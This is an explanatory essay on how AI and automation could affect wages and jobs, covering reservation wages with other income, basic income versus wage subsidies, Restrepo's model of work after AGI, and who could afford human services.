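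Meaningful jobs may attract more than their share of displaced workers. Someone who has to accept a pay cut anyway may prefer to take it in a job she admires. Licences protect nurses and certified teachers from some of this competition, but people who can't get a licence add to the crowding in tutoring, unlicensed care work and art instead.

Some people may also be shut out of these jobs because they lack personal connections. Collier argues in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* that people will get relational jobs through relationships. An analyst who moves to a new city to start again as a carer may be kind and capable, but families may prefer to hire someone their friends already know.

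### What another income does to pay

Workers' reservation wages also depend on their income from other sources. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, model people who receive income from capital or government benefits as well as from work. Someone whose other income doesn't cover her basic needs has to work if she can. Once it does, she works only if the pay and enjoyment of the work make up for the free time she loses.

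In a simple version of their model, where each extra dollar matters less the more she has, her reservation wage is

w* = (v − a)(T − c₀)

Here T is her other income, c₀ is the minimum she needs to survive, v is the value she puts on her first hour of free time, and a is the enjoyment she would get from her first hour of work. If a is larger than v, she will work without pay. The table assumes c₀ is $10,000 and v is 1, and shows the lowest full-time yearly pay rate at which each of three people would do any work.

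| Other income | No enjoyment (a = 0) | Some enjoyment (a = 0.5) | Loves the work (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| $40,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 | $0 |
| $70,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $0 |

As their other income rises, the first person soon stops working unless her pay is high. The second will give up more and more pay for an enjoyable job, $5,000 at first and eventually $30,000. The third will work at any wage, which she couldn't afford to do without other income. So a basic income could make dull jobs harder to fill and lead many more people to seek work as painters or teachers.

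Some people who didn't need wages have worked anyway. Collier describes Susan Ostrander's 1984 study of upper-class women in an American city. Only one had a paid job, but all sat on the boards of institutions such as the opera, the symphony or hospitals and raised money for them. Most enjoyed it, while about a third disliked it but felt they ought to do it. One said she liked the "illusion of being useful".

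Korinek and Juelfs find that benefits raise wages, because people who can afford to work less do so and employers have to compete for the remaining labor. Their model treats all workers as alike. In a job that many people love, benefits could lower pay instead. Suppose tutoring pays $20 an hour after the 400 displaced workers join. If a basic income lets 200 people who would rather not tutor quit, pay recovers to $22.50. If it instead lets another 200 enthusiasts tutor for any wage, pay falls to $17.50.

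### Should governments pay people to work?

Korinek and Juelfs also ask who should work if the aim is to maximize total well-being. Their answer is to phase out work gradually as machines produce more, starting with the people who produce least and enjoy their jobs least. People who love their work enough would never stop, even if what they produced had no economic value. This is nearly the opposite of a welfare system that requires people with poor job prospects to work for their benefits.

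Korinek and Juelfs therefore disagree with Ozimek about wage subsidies. He wants to encourage work because he thinks it matters for people's well-being. They reply that with an unconditional income, people who enjoy work could do it anyway. They would subsidize work only if it benefits others in ways the worker's pay doesn't reflect, or if the worker underestimates how much it benefits her.

Research that Korinek and Juelfs cite finds that losing a job harms people's health and family life, while retirement tends to make people happier. Retired people have usually chosen to stop and feel that they have earned it. A 45-year-old illustrator who loses her clients may feel more like an unemployed person than a retired one, at least until attitudes to work change. If she values working for paying clients, a subsidy would let her keep doing so, while a basic income might not.

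### Wages after full automation

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what people would earn in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the ability to do all valuable work given enough computing power. The paper divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, which might include the arts, hospitality and design.

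The economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside machines. It may leave some supplementary work entirely to humans. In both cases, a person can't earn more than the value of the computing power needed to replace her. Suppose replacing an hour of a potter's work would take computing power that could otherwise produce $30 worth of goods. If potters charged more than $30 an hour, automating their work would be profitable. If so many people want to be potters that they charge only $12, nobody will automate it.

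Crowding can therefore protect a job. Restrepo's supplementary workers keep theirs because there are so many of them that their pay is low. A meaning discount would add to this effect by attracting even more people. The jobs would survive in that people would still be paid to do them, but Restrepo doesn't expect the pay to grow with the economy.

Workers' share of income would fall towards zero. For example, suppose people and machines each supply the equivalent of 100 units of computing power, so that workers receive half of all income. If the machines' computing power doubles every two years, they supply 3,200 units after a decade and workers' share is 3 percent. Workers needn't be poorer than before, but almost all the growth has gone to the owners of computers.

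Restrepo argues that workers' total pay would be at least as high as before AI. A group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least that much outside it. Some workers would still earn less, since the argument covers only total pay. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI needs land and energy, and data centres might outbid the workers for both.

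Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that the comparison reassures today's workers, who already live in a partly automated economy. They note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of people's jobs. They also think there is some work that no amount of computing power can replicate. For example, fans watch athletes partly for the human struggle, which a faster robot doesn't provide.

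Restrepo answers such objections by arguing that enough computing power may make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI system knew them perfectly, never got tired and had the skills of the best therapists. Many people might not, but the example is more convincing when the customer wants a result, such as less anxiety, than when she wants a particular person to have chosen to spend time with her.

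Some economists are more confident that human work will always be worth something. *What will remain for people to do* argues that even if machines are better at everything, it is efficient to leave people the tasks in which they have a comparative advantage, meaning those where machines' lead is smallest. Korinek and Juelfs accept the logic but say it doesn't guarantee a living wage. Trade theory assumes that a country's workers exist and describes how best to employ them, but it doesn't establish that their pay would cover food and rent.

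### Who could afford human services?

Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people do only because customers prefer a human. They argue that such jobs will survive only if customers can tell people from machines, still prefer people when machines do the job as well or better, and have enough income to pay for human work. If ownership of AI stays concentrated, most people could lack that income. In 2019, 47 percent of American families owned no shares, even indirectly, and the typical family's wealth equaled only about two years of income.

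A few very rich customers could employ many people, but not in the same jobs that would exist if income were spread evenly. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 households with two children each, machines earn $500 million a year. If every household gets an equal share, each has $50,000 and can help pay for schools. With classes of 25, the town's 20,000 children need 800 teachers. If 100 households own all the machines, each has $5 million, but they have only 200 children in total. Even with one teacher for every two children, they would employ only 100 teachers.

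The owners could spend the rest of their money on chefs, gardeners and musicians, so the total number of human jobs might not fall. But the number of jobs in teaching and care depends more on how many people can pay than on how much money there is in total, because a rich child doesn't need 50 teachers. Trammell adds that the rich may not want to spend their money on human services at all. Some already compete for status by owning companies, and he expects wealth to become concentrated among those who prefer investing to consuming.

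Lost wages can also reduce demand for the work of people who still have jobs. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models a region whose residents spend part of their income on local services, while the company that supplies AI is based elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 workers lose jobs that paid $50,000 a year, and the money that paid their wages now goes to an AI company in another state. If they had been spending 40 percent of their income on local services such as childcare and piano lessons, those services lose $20 million a year, enough to pay 400 people the same wage.

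Governments can prevent much of this by spreading the income or by buying the services themselves. Korinek and Juelfs mention a proposal to make large companies give shares to a public fund that would pay every citizen a yearly dividend. They calculated in 2022 that a basic income of $1,000 a month for every American would take almost all federal revenue, so it would be hard to afford before AI had greatly increased output. A government could also hire teachers and carers directly, which would create jobs even if some families would rather spend a cash payment on something else.
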